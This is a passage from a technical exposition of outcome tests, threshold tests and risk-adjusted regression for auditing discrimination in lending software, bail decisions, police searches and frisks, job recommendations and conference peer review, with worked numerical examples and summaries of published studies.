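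The Maryland result depends on which road is studied. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) largely reproduced it, then examined all the searches the state police had recorded.

| Searches | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95, 1995–99 | 32.6% | 34.9% | 12.4% |
| All of Maryland, 1995–99 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 10.2% |
| Interstate 95, 1995–2006 | 27.7% | 26.1% | 7.7% |
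| Rest of Maryland, 1995–2006 | 40.8% | 29.3% | 9.5% |

Away from the road named in the lawsuit, searches of Black drivers succeeded much less often than searches of white drivers. Police may have changed their behaviour where they expected scrutiny. Or they may patrol high-crime areas more heavily, which lowers hit rates there for everyone, and more minority drivers may use those roads. When Sanga compared searches in the same locations, the Black–white gap in hit rates for 1995–2006 fell from 9.8 to 7.7 percentage points. But controlling for location could hide discrimination if commanders sent too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

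Dharmapala and Ross (2003) questioned the model in a reply also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*. They assumed that police often never see an offender and that offences differ in severity. With those changes, the Interstate 95 data fit prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the other direction, depending on which equilibrium drivers and police have reached. Persico and Todd (2008) defended the original model with Maryland data in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*.

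The model doesn't fit most lending software well. Drivers can choose not to carry drugs, but borrowers can't adjust their finances until everyone the lender approves is equally likely to repay. Someone auditing a lender therefore has to find the marginal cases.

### Lenient and strict judges

When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, an auditor can study the defendants near the margin. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases more of them before trial, the extra defendants released are the marginal ones. The auditor can work out how they behaved as a group without knowing which individuals they were.

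Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. The strict judge releases 500 from each group, and the lenient judge releases 600 from each.

| Defendants | Rearrests among the strict judge's 500 | Rearrests among the lenient judge's 600 | Average rate, lenient judge | Rate among the extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 140 | 23.3% | 40% |
| Black | 150 | 168 | 28% | 18% |

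The last column divides the additional rearrests by the additional releases. Because rearrest is a bad outcome, a lower rate at the margin means a stricter standard. The marginal rates show that these judges released Black defendants only if their risk of rearrest was much lower, although the averages suggest that Black defendants faced a more lenient standard.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this idea to court records from Miami and Philadelphia. They measured each judge's leniency from the judge's other cases, separately for white and Black defendants, and used it to estimate rearrest rates among marginally released defendants. The rearrest rate before the case ended was 22.2 percentage points higher for white defendants in a weighted average over judges, and 23.1 points higher when every judge counted equally. Simple averages pointed, if anything,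 to bias against white defendants. When they applied the hit-rate test of Knowles and colleagues to the same data, they found no bias.

These estimates assume that the choice of judge affects rearrest only through the decision to release. They also assume that lenient judges release everyone that stricter judges would, since otherwise the extra 100 defendants in the example would be a mixture of people whom only one judge would release and people whom only the other would. Judges' leniency also varies in steps rather than continuously, so some of the defendants in the comparison are not exactly marginal. Arnold and colleagues put the largest error from this at 1.1 points, which is far too small to explain the result.

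Hostility to Black defendants and exaggerated beliefs about how dangerous they are could each produce the same gap at the margin. Arnold and colleagues think mistaken stereotypes are the more likely cause, because Black and white judges showed the same bias and the least experienced part-time judges showed more of it. An auditor who has to establish intent would need this kind of evidence as well as the gap.

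With only one piece of software, there is no stricter decision-maker to compare it with. But if a lender lowers its cutoff and the pool of applicants stays the same, the newly approved borrowers serve the same purpose as the extra 100 defendants.

### What a gap at the margin means

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that even perfect knowledge of marginal outcomes may not reveal bias. In their model, a judge releases a defendant of race r with other characteristics v if the expected misconduct is no greater than a threshold:

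E(misconduct | r, v) ≤ c(r, v) + λ(r, v) + β(r, v)

Here c is the harm detention would do, λ covers errors in the judge's predictions or in the measured outcome, and β is the judge's taste for releasing people of that kind. If the threshold depends on v, marginal defendants of different races may face different thresholds for reasons unrelated to race.

For example, suppose a judge accepts up to a 30% risk of misconduct from defendants with jobs, because jail would cause them to lose those jobs, and up to a 20% risk from defendants without jobs. The judge applies the same limits to both races.

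| Defendants | Risk | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, employed | 30% | 30% | Just released |
| White, unemployed | 35% | 20% | Detained |
| Black, employed | 15% | 30% | Released |
| Black, unemployed | 20% | 20% | Just released |

The marginal white defendant has a 30% risk and the marginal Black defendant a 20% risk. A marginal outcome test would indicate bias against Black defendants, although the judge's limits do not depend on race. This result holds regardless of how many people in each group have jobs. Canay and colleagues prove that a biased judge can also pass the test, and that a judge biased against one race can appear biased against the other.

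They also show that the test works if the threshold varies only with the judge and the defendant's race, because the difference in marginal outcomes then equals the difference in thresholds. This condition rules out, for example, judges who care about jobs or families and judges whose prediction errors vary with a defendant's manner. Even when it holds, the difference does not separate taste from error or from the judge's other legitimate aims.

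Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by defining bias differently. Hull calls a judge unbiased if the judge's ranking of defendants accurately predicts misconduct given some set of information that includes race, and the judge applies one cutoff to everyone. Such a judge always has equal marginal outcomes, so unequal marginal outcomes prove that a judge is biased in this sense. The cause may be prejudice, a false stereotype or the pursuit of some other goal.

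Hull objects that the definition used by Canay and colleagues depends on what the analyst counts as the judge's information. A judge might forget to ask certain questions but predict accurately from the answers to the others and hold both races to the same standard. If the analyst's v includes the answers to the forgotten questions, this judge violates Canay and colleagues' condition but is unbiased under Hull's definition.

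Both sides agree that the judge who protects jobs fails the test. Hull counts this as bias because the judge strayed from the task of preventing misconduct, while Canay and colleagues call the judge unbiased because race played no part in the limits. Their definition is more relevant to an audit of disparate treatment, since a concern for jobs is not a decision based on race unless someone adopted it for its racial effect. Hull's result is still useful when the decision maker has one clearly stated objective. An auditor should therefore establish what the lender or court was trying to achieve before calculating any success rates. A bank that also values the other products its borrowers buy may accept more defaults from some customers than from others for reasons unrelated to race.

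A passing result is also weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. Hull describes a study by Feigenberg and Miller of traffic stops in Texas, in which searches passed the marginal test even though troopers searched minority drivers more often. Among drivers with similar recorded characteristics, troopers seemed to pick cars almost at random within each group, but at a higher rate for minorities. If drivers in both groups are equally likely to carry contraband, random searches have equal hit rates even if troopers search one group much more often.

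Hull suggests a further check that would detect this. If a judge ranks defendants accurately, each additional person the judge releases should be riskier than the last. If the risk stays flat or falls as releases increase, the judge is predicting badly or pursuing another aim, even if marginal outcomes are equal across races.

### Logged scores and a known cutoff

With software, the marginal cases are much easier to find. If the lender keeps each applicant's score S and the cutoff s*, the auditor can look directly at borrowers whose scores only just qualified. The standard that group c effectively faced is

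m(c) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s*, C = c)

and the test compares m(1) with m(0). *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) calls a system marginal outcome fair if the two are equal. The comparison closely resembles a check of calibration, which asks whether people with a given score succeed at the rate the score implies. As Hull points out, for an algorithm with a fixed cutoff the marginal outcome test is simply a comparison of the groups' calibration at that cutoff.

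Few applicants score exactly s*, so the auditor needs a band of scores just above it. The band can't extend below the cutoff, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. A wide band contains more borrowers but brings back infra-marginality on a small scale. Suppose the band runs from 85 to 95 and the score is exactly right for everyone. If group 0's borrowers in the band average 91 and group 1's average 88, their repayment rates will differ by three points without any difference in standards. Controlling for the score within the band removes this false gap:

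Y = a + bC + dS + error

The coefficient b is then the difference in success between members of the two groups with the same score.

A narrow band leaves few borrowers to compare. If the true rates are 88% and 82%, and the band contains 100 borrowers from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so an auditor could easily miss the six-point gap. With 1,000 borrowers from each group, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the gap would be clear.

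In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) ran this test on an older version of InstaJob, a LinkedIn system that notifies members about new job postings. InstaJob scored each pairing of a member with a job and sent a notification if the score passed a common cutoff. The outcome was zero if the member did not apply, a fraction if the member applied but the recruiter did not respond, and one if the recruiter responded. They limited the test to the lowest-scoring tenth of notified pairings and controlled for the remaining differences in score.

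Men did better than women with the same score, so the common cutoff held men to a higher standard. Correcting the scores without changing the number of notifications for each job moved notifications from women to men and to members of unknown gender, and raised the predicted number of successful outcomes by almost 1%. Recruiters' preferences could account for part of the gap, since their responses were part of the outcome. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) found the same pattern in InstaJob data with a method that needs only the order of candidates. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man tended to have the better outcome.

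Two groups with the same score can have different risks because a score is an average over people with the same inputs. For instance, the lender that predicts from income alone gives everyone in its second band a score of 85%, although the two groups in it repay at 88% and 82%. The same thing can happen when most of the training data come from one group and the inputs predict repayment differently in the other, or when the people in the training data differ from those the system now scores.

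A gap at the cutoff is therefore evidence of a double standard, but not of disparate treatment, since the income-only lender has such a gap without looking at the group. If that lender removed the gap by adjusting each group's scores, as Yu and Saint-Jacques did in their calculation, it would break the credit rules.

Equal outcomes at the cutoff don't rule out discrimination either. A lender that redlines can give everyone in a minority neighbourhood a very low score and score all other applicants accurately. The residents it refuses won't appear in the band just above the cutoff, and the borrowers in that band will repay at the same rate in both groups. The evidence of discrimination is that the lender refused residents who would have repaid, but it has no repayment records for people it refused.

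### Applicants who respond to the rule

So far the lender has taken applicants' reliability as given. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, consider a decision maker who commits to a rule in advance, knowing that people will adapt to it. They mention automated loan decisions and résumé screening as examples. Such a lender might refuse some profitable applicants because a stricter cutoff encourages others to improve their finances.

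Applied to the hypothetical lender, their condition for the best cutoff in each group balances two effects of raising it slightly:

(number of extra refusals) × (1,000R − 850) = (number of people who become reliable) × (gain from each)

The left side is the profit lost on marginal applicants. If nobody changes their behaviour, the right side is zero, R is 85% in both groups and Becker's test works.

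Suppose that raising the cutoff by one point refuses 20 more of every 1,000 applicants. This also prompts one person in group 1, but nobody in group 0, to become a reliable borrower. If the lender approves 80% of reliable borrowers and 40% of unreliable ones, it gains 0.8 × $150 + 0.4 × $850 = $460 when an unreliable borrower becomes reliable. It should therefore be willing to give up $460 / 20 = $23 of profit on each extra refusal, which puts R at 87.3% for group 1. Marginal borrowers from group 1 will repay more often than those from group 0, even though the lender wants only profit.

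In the model of Knowles and colleagues, police decide whether to search each car as it comes, taking drivers' behaviour as given, so the marginal test remains valid even though drivers respond to searches. By contrast, a lender that commits to a rule by fixing it in software and publicising it can choose the rule with applicants' responses in mind.

Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test, but it requires a lot of data. For each group, the auditor needs the system's false positive and false negative rates as well as the outcomes at the margin. The auditor also has to estimate how much people's behaviour changes when the cutoff moves, which requires either a model of their incentives or data from lenders with slightly different cutoffs. A lender that explains a gap by incentives should be able to show that applicants knew about the cutoff and could respond to it, and that the lender considered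 their response when setting the cutoff.

Even a convincing explanation of this kind is a defense only against the charge of prejudice. The lender in the example chose a higher cutoff for group 1 because of how that group responds, so it intentionally treated applicants differently by group. If the groups are defined by race or sex, that is disparate treatment, no matter how much the cutoffs increase the lender's profits.

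## Combining success rates with decision rates

To study borrowers near the cutoff, an auditor needs logged scores or several decision makers with different standards. But often a lender provides only the number of applicants, approvals and repaid loans in each group. Repayment rates alone can mislead because of infra-marginality, so two newer tests combine them with approval rates. The threshold test estimates each group's cutoff but relies on strong assumptions about how risk is distributed. The robust outcome test assumes less, but it only identifies which group faces the higher cutoff, and in many cases it is inconclusive.

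### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test for police searches. In their model, an officer who stops a driver weighs up everything visible and arrives at a probability R that the driver is carrying contraband. The officer searches if R is at least t, a cutoff that can differ by race and by police department, and finds contraband with probability R. The rates in the records then depend on the cutoff:

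search rate = Pr(R ≥ t)

hit rate = average of R among drivers with R ≥ t

The auditor doesn't need to know what the officer saw, because unrecorded evidence, such as a driver's nervousness, only adds to the variation in R. The method therefore avoids the omitted-variable bias of a benchmark test.

However, a group's decision rate and success rate are not enough to determine its cutoff. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates fit cutoffs of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. They fit cutoffs of 30% and 25% equally well if the second group's risks are more spread out. The same rates could therefore result from discrimination against either group.

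The model describes each group's risks in each department by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with a mean and a concentration (how tightly the risks cluster). With the cutoff, that makes three unknowns for every two observed rates. To reduce the number, Simoiu and colleagues build each mean and concentration from one part that depends only on race and another that depends only on the department:

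mean = logit⁻¹(φ_race + φ_department)

concentration = exp(λ_race + λ_department)

The first line implies that the odds of a stopped driver having contraband differ between two races by the same factor in every department. With 100 departments and four racial groups, the data supply 800 rates. The restriction cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, so the data can determine them. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the answer would come from the priors, which are the analyst's assumptions about plausible values, made before seeing the data. The priors still matter in departments with few stops, where they pull the estimates towards the state average, though the results held up under different priors.

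They applied the test to the North Carolina stops mentioned earlier, made by the state's 100 largest police departments. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Testing for Racial Discrimination in Police Searches of Motor Vehicles* (2016) reports that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on considerably less evidence than white and Asian drivers.

The shape of the distribution is also an assumption. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) replaced the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. In lending, it assumes that the signals from reliable and unreliable applicants follow two normal curves with the same spread, δ standard deviations apart. If a lender approves 60% of a group and 90% of those borrowers repay, the cutoff must be about 80% when δ is 1 but about 62% when δ is 2. The cutoff is lower in the second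 case because the lender can tell applicants apart more easily, so its average borrower is further above the cutoff.

The auditor should therefore refit the model with different distributions and priors. This used to be slow, but Pierson and colleagues used a faster version of the test to run it nearly 100 times in less than a day, which would have taken about two months with the older method. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) fitted each American state separately, whereas the faster version can fit 22 million stops from across the country in 30 minutes.

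An auditor of a single lender also needs a substitute for the police departments, such as regions with different applicants. This is easier if software applies the same cutoffs in every region. With ten regions and two groups, there are 40 observed rates and only 24 unknowns, 22 for the risk distributions and two for the cutoffs. The estimates still depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions and on the groups differing in the same way in every region. Gaebler and Goel likewise criticize the threshold test, which Goel helped to develop, because it is sensitive to the form of the model and the data alone do not identify the cutoffs.

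### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's alternative, published in *PNAS* in March 2025, compares two groups' approval rates and repayment rates. If the lender approves group 1 less often and group 1's borrowers repay more often, the test indicates that group 1 faces a higher cutoff.

Their theorem gives the conditions under which this conclusion is correct. Suppose the lender approves applicants in each group whose R is at least that group's cutoff, and that R can take any value between 0 and 1 in both groups. Suppose also that Pr(C = 1 | R = r) is monotonic in r. In other words, as risk r rises, group 1's share of the people at that risk either never falls or never rises. If

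0 < Pr(A = 1 | C = 1) < Pr(A = 1 | C = 0)

and

Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, C = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, C = 0)

then t₁ > t₀. Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove a more general version that also covers risks that take only a few values, as in the next example.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. In group 0, 100 have a 60% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance, 300 have an 80% chance and 400 have a 90% chance. In group 1, the corresponding numbers are 400, 300, 200 and 100. Group 1's share of the applicants falls from 80% at the lowest chance of repaying to 20% at the highest, so the condition holds. Group 0's cutoff is 80%, so the lender approves 70% of the group, and 85.7% of those borrowers repay.

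| Cutoff for group 1 | Group 1 approved | Group 1 borrowers who repay | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 76.7% | Inconclusive |
| 80% | 30% | 83.3% | Inconclusive |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | Group 1 faces a higher cutoff |

In the first two rows, a benchmark test would wrongly suggest discrimination against group 1. In the second row, an ordinary outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender favours group 1. Both tests point to discrimination against group 1 only in the last row, where the lender does discriminate against that group.

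The proof shows that if group 1's cutoff is no higher than group 0's, the two gaps can't both appear. Under the monotonicity condition, one group's applicants are better risks overall and also better risks on average among people above any given cutoff.

- If group 1 is the weaker group, its borrowers repay no more often than group 0's when the cutoffs are equal. A lower cutoff for group 1 lets in weaker borrowers and reduces its repayment rate further. Group 1 therefore can't have the higher repayment rate.
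- If group 1 is the stronger group, the lender approves it at least as often as group 0 when the cutoffs are equal. A lower cutoff for group 1 only adds approvals. Group 1 therefore can't have the lower approval rate.

The auditor doesn't need to know which group is stronger, because one of the two gaps is impossible in either case.

With real data, the auditor must also allow for chance. Gaebler and Goel suggest running a one-sided test on each gap and reporting the larger p-value. In the last row of the table, the approval gap is far too large to be due to chance. But only 100 members of group 1 got loans, so the p-value for the repayment gap is about 0.10, and the auditor shouldn't yet draw a conclusion. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, that p-value would be below 0.001.

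### When the condition fails

The bank described earlier, which approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, shows how the robust outcome test can fail. Suppose it has equal numbers of white and Black applicants. Among white applicants, 60% have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Among Black applicants, 40% have a 99% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. The bank approves Black applicants less often, and its Black borrowers repay more often, so the test would indicate discrimination even though the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone. The condition fails because the Black share of applicants falls from 60% among those with a 50% chance to zero among those with a 95% chance, then rises to 100% among those with a 99% chance.

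Gaebler and Goel give a similar example with smooth distributions. A lender with a single 50% cutoff approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. The second group's risks are more spread out, so fewer of its members qualify, but those who do are further above the cutoff on average.

The condition should hold, at least roughly, when the lender can predict repayment about equally well in both groups. If both groups' risks follow beta distributions, it holds exactly when the two curves cross only once. Thin credit files could break it, because when a lender knows little about most members of a group, its predictions for them cluster around the group's average, while its predictions for the other group spread out.

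Gaebler and Goel looked for such problems in four kinds of decision. For each, they fitted a model to predict the outcome, sorted people into ten bands by predicted risk, and plotted the minority share in each band. The last column of the table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

| Decision | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
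| Lending | 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform, scored by a model trained on about 260,000 borrowers | 73% |
| Bail | About 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending | 68% |
| Police searches | About 1.1 million pedestrian stops in New York, scored by a model trained on about 800,000 frisks | 79% |
| Law school admissions | About 23,000 students who started law school in 1991, with passing the bar exam as the outcome | 79% |

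In all four, the share rose or fell fairly steadily. The evidence is indirect because the models lacked some information the decision makers had. The lending model also learned only from people who had received loans, and it inferred race from names and addresses.

To find out whether the irregularities mattered, Gaebler and Goel simulated decisions with these risk distributions, varying each group's cutoff across the whole range. When the cutoffs were equal, the robust test was almost always, and correctly, inconclusive. When it did report discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The standard outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decision maker favoured. The results were similar when the chance of approval rose gradually with R instead of jumping from zero to one at a cutoff. A gradual rise better describes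 a system whose staff sometimes override the score.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. Each agency had stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people. Because a search is a burden, the signs of discrimination against a group are the reverse of those in lending: police search the group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

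The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The standard outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research on policing. The earlier research offers only modest support for the new test, since several of the studies used related methods.

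They also couldn't check the monotonicity condition in California, because officers there record many details only when they carry out a search. They relied instead on the New York data, which cover pedestrian stops, whereas most of the California stops involve vehicles. The reliability of the California findings therefore depends on the assumption that police can judge risk about equally well in each group.

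### An inconclusive result does not clear the system

When one group has both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate, the robust test is inconclusive. The lender may be using the same cutoff for everyone or a lower cutoff for either group.

The taste-based lender from the first example shows how much the test can miss. The lender sets a stricter cutoff for group 1 and approves 75% of group 0 but only 25% of group 1. The test is still inconclusive because group 1's borrowers repay slightly less often (92% against 93.3%).

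This happens most often when the groups' overall repayment rates are far apart. Gaebler and Goel explain that the lender has to raise the weaker group's cutoff a long way before that group's borrowers repay more often than the stronger group's. It also has to raise the stronger group's cutoff a long way before it approves that group less often than the weaker one. In the simulations, law school admissions had the largest gap between groups and many inconclusive results. A lender whose applicant groups differ widely in income could therefore apply a substantial double standard without failing the test.

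### Borderline papers at a conference

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapted the test to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior reviewer called an area chair decides the close cases. Of 31,711 papers submitted from 2019 to 2025, 10,416 were close to the acceptance threshold. Among these, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted less often than other papers with the same scores, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. Under a stricter test, this gap could not be distinguished from chance, but a gap of 2.8 points in the 2026 submissions could.

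If area chairs had demanded more from authors at less prestigious institutions, the papers they accepted from those authors should have done better afterwards. Instead, those papers received fewer citations than accepted papers with the same scores from prestigious institutions. Across 27 combinations of group, outcome and decision, Ibrahim and colleagues found none in which the same group had both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes. They also tested rejected papers, since ICLR makes those public and many later appear elsewhere, whereas a lender has no comparable record of the people it refuses.

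Accepted papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries received more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, so an ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against them. The robust test, which also checks acceptance rates, did not indicate discrimination because area chairs had accepted such papers at a slightly higher rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues insist that their negative result does not clear the area chairs. Reviewing is supposed to be anonymous, yet the prestige gap was 3.4 points among papers already posted online under their authors' names and only 0.2 points among the rest. This pattern would make sense if area chairs used an author's institution to predict a paper's quality. If such predictions are accurate, outcome tests can't detect the practice, even though anonymous review exists to prevent it. For the same reason, the robust test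 would miss a lender that feeds sex into an accurate credit model and applies a single cutoff.

The theorem concerns unadjusted acceptance rates, but the study adjusts them for reviewers' scores. The study also uses citations and similar measures in place of the quality that area chairs were trying to judge. Prestigious authors may attract more citations for equally good work, which could hide a higher standard for everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but this may not remove the whole effect.

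### Ranked lists

Some systems produce an ordered list of candidates instead of approving or refusing them, so there is no approval rate to compare. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* uses the order itself. An unbiased system that tries to put the best candidates first ranks them by expected outcome. For any arrangement g of the groups in the list, and any position a above position b, it must therefore satisfy

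E(Yₐ − Y_b | arrangement g) ≥ 0

where E is the average over many lists. If women ranked directly above men have worse outcomes on average than those men, swapping them would improve the list, so the system isn't simply ranking by expected outcome. The auditor only has to compare neighbouring positions, because the inequalities for more distant positions follow from those.

In the study of LinkedIn's InstaJobs notifications, the auditors ranked up to 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. Men did better on average than the women ranked directly above them at all ten pairs of neighbouring positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. Men also did better on average than the women ranked directly below them.

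As with approvals, a biased ranking can still pass the test. A small penalty against one group may not reverse the average difference between neighbours, because the higher candidate is usually somewhat better to begin with. Longer lists can reveal smaller penalties because neighbours are closer in expected outcome. If expected outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by about 0.09 on average in a list of ten and by about 0.01 in a list of a hundred.

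Position can also affect the outcome, for instance when people click more on whatever comes first. If moving up one place raises clicks by 10%, the auditor should multiply the lower candidate's clicks by 1.1 before comparing neighbours. Estimating that effect normally requires an experiment that shuffles the order.

### Checking the condition for a scoring system

For software that logs its scores, an auditor can check monotonicity much as Gaebler and Goel did.

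1. Collect the scores of all applicants, including those the system refused.
2. Use repayment records to estimate how the chance of repayment rises with the score, separately for each group. This step is necessary because the same score can mean a different risk in each group.
3. Put all the applicants together, sort them into ten bands by estimated risk, and calculate group 1's share of each band.
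4. Check whether the share moves in one direction from the lowest band to the highest, allowing for sampling error.

The condition would be supported if group 1's share fell from 60% in the lowest band to 25% in the highest without rising again along the way. If the share starts at 50%, drops to 30% in the middle and climbs back to 45%, group 1's risks are more spread out than group 0's, and the test could wrongly indicate a higher cutoff for group 1. To find out how serious this is, the auditor can apply the same cutoff to both groups' estimated risks, repeat this for each possible cutoff, and check whether the test indicates discrimination. If it does so near the lender's actual cutoff, a positive result would be unreliable.

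Ibrahim and colleagues used a quicker check, comparing the variance of reviewers' scores in the two groups. The ratio of the variances was 1.01 for institutional prestige. But they calculated it only for borderline papers, and restricting both groups to the same narrow range of scores makes their variances similar almost automatically. An auditor should compare the variances across the full range of applicants.

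The second step is the weakest part of the procedure because nobody below the cutoff received a loan, so the auditor has to extend the estimated curve into a range with no repayment records. A failed check may itself be worth investigating. Gaebler and Goel suggest that it could mean the decision makers ignored important information to disguise discrimination, as redlining lenders did when they disregarded individual borrowers' creditworthiness.

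An auditor who can accurately estimate every applicant's risk does not have to rely on group averages. Gaebler and Goel say that methods that use these individual estimates, such as risk-adjusted regression, may then be more appropriate.

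## Comparing people for whom the decision has equal estimated utility

Two applicants who are equally likely to repay are worth the same to the hypothetical lender, even if nothing else in their files matches. In risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues developed, the auditor therefore estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, then compares approval rates between members of the two groups who have the same estimate.

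### Estimating risk, then comparing decisions

First, the auditor fits a model that predicts repayment from everything the lender knew before it decided. Only borrowers have repayment records, so the auditor fits the model to their data and uses it to estimate R for all applicants, including those the lender refused. This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. The auditor can use any accurate prediction method, because nobody has to interpret the model's coefficients. Jung and colleagues fit the model on one part of the data and run the comparison on another, so no applicant's estimate depends on that applicant's own outcome.

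The second step compares decisions at each level of risk. Let p₁(r) be the share of group 1 applicants with risk r whom the lender approves, and p₀(r) the same share for group 0. In the 2019 version of the paper, the quantity of interest is

∫₀¹ [log(p₁(r) / (1 − p₁(r))) − log(p₀(r) / (1 − p₀(r)))] f(r) dr

where f(r) describes how common each level of risk is among all applicants. The brackets contain the difference between the two groups' log-odds of approval. If the lender approves 60% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 at some level of risk, the odds are 1.5 and 3, so group 1's odds are half of group 0's. The integral averages such differences over everyone's risk.

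Few applicants have exactly the same risk, so Jung and colleagues approximate the integral with a logistic regression that has only two ingredients, group and risk:

Pr(A = 1 | C, R) = logit⁻¹(θC + g(R))

Here g is a curve that relates risk to decisions. It can be a straight line in the log-odds of R, a separate level for each band of risk, or a smooth curve. The coefficient θ estimates the average difference in log-odds, and e^θ is an odds ratio, which equals 1 if the lender treats equally risky members of the two groups alike. The later version of the paper uses a linear regression instead:

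Pr(A = 1 | C, R) = α + βC + γR

Its coefficient β is a gap in approval rates, which is easier to explain to a court than an odds ratio.

### How much a variable can explain

A risk-adjusted regression adjusts for each control only to the extent that it predicts repayment, whereas an all-covariate regression adjusts for it according to how much weight the lender gave it in the decision.

A lender's software might deduct ten percentage points from the predicted repayment chance of anyone who lives in a certain neighbourhood, when living there lowers the chance by only two. A resident who would have a 90% chance elsewhere has a true chance of 88%, but the software estimates 80% and refuses the loan. It approves an outsider whose chance is also 88%. A risk-adjusted regression compares these two people because their risk is the same, whereas an all-covariate regression does not because they live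 in different places. If residents make up 60% of group 1's applicants at this level of risk and 10% of group 0's, the lender approves 40% of these applicants in group 1 and 90% in group 0, a gap of 50 points. If the software deducted only two points, it would approve them all and there would be no gap.

Jung and colleagues describe the method as a formal version of Ayres's proposal to cap the coefficients. Ayres would ask experts how much extra interest an undocumented loan justifies. The risk model instead estimates such effects from repayment records, for several hundred variables at once. In the *Griggs* example, the diploma does not predict performance, so it drops out of the comparison and the 20-point gap in promotions reappears. A real diploma would probably predict performance slightly, as Jung and colleagues concede, and would then account for a little of the gap.

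The auditor no longer has to classify variables as legitimate or illegitimate. But the choice of outcome determines what counts as a justification, so a badly chosen outcome affects every comparison.

### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person is armed may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method because their one stated purpose is the officer's safety, and police record whether they find a weapon. A federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* in 2013 that the police had carried out such stops with racial animus.

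Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, using the officers' forms, which record the suspected crime, the time and place, and reasons for the stop such as a "suspicious bulge". They then used it to estimate the chance that each person stopped in 2010 and 2011 was carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians.

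| Held constant | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, police precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

An odds ratio of 2 means that if officers frisk 44% of white pedestrians at a given level of risk, they frisk 61% of equally risky Black pedestrians. With an odds ratio of 1.2, they would frisk 49% of those Black pedestrians.

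The risk-adjusted ratios exceed the raw ones because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. Officers acting on risk alone would therefore have frisked white people more often. The all-covariate ratios are low because that regression controls for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more for some races than for others but which only weakly predict whether someone has a weapon. These ratios are low even though Jung and colleagues left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race.

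These estimates cover only what officers did after stopping someone. The lower risk among stopped minority pedestrians suggests that police also stopped them on less evidence, but that inference is an ordinary outcome test and has the problem of infra-marginality. The frisk estimates also depend on the officers' forms. If officers saw signs of danger that they did not record, the estimated risks are wrong for some people, and an auditor has to bound that error to check whether the conclusion still holds.

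### A simulation in which nobody uses race

An odds ratio of 2 is not enough to conclude that officers took race into account, as Jung and colleagues showed with artificial data. From the real stops, they estimated the probability of a frisk and the probability of finding a weapon, using every recorded variable except race. They then drew ten million records from the real data, keeping each person's race, and generated new frisks and weapons from the two probabilities after adding a small amount of random noise. The artificial officers responded to furtive movements much as the real ones had, but did not consider race.

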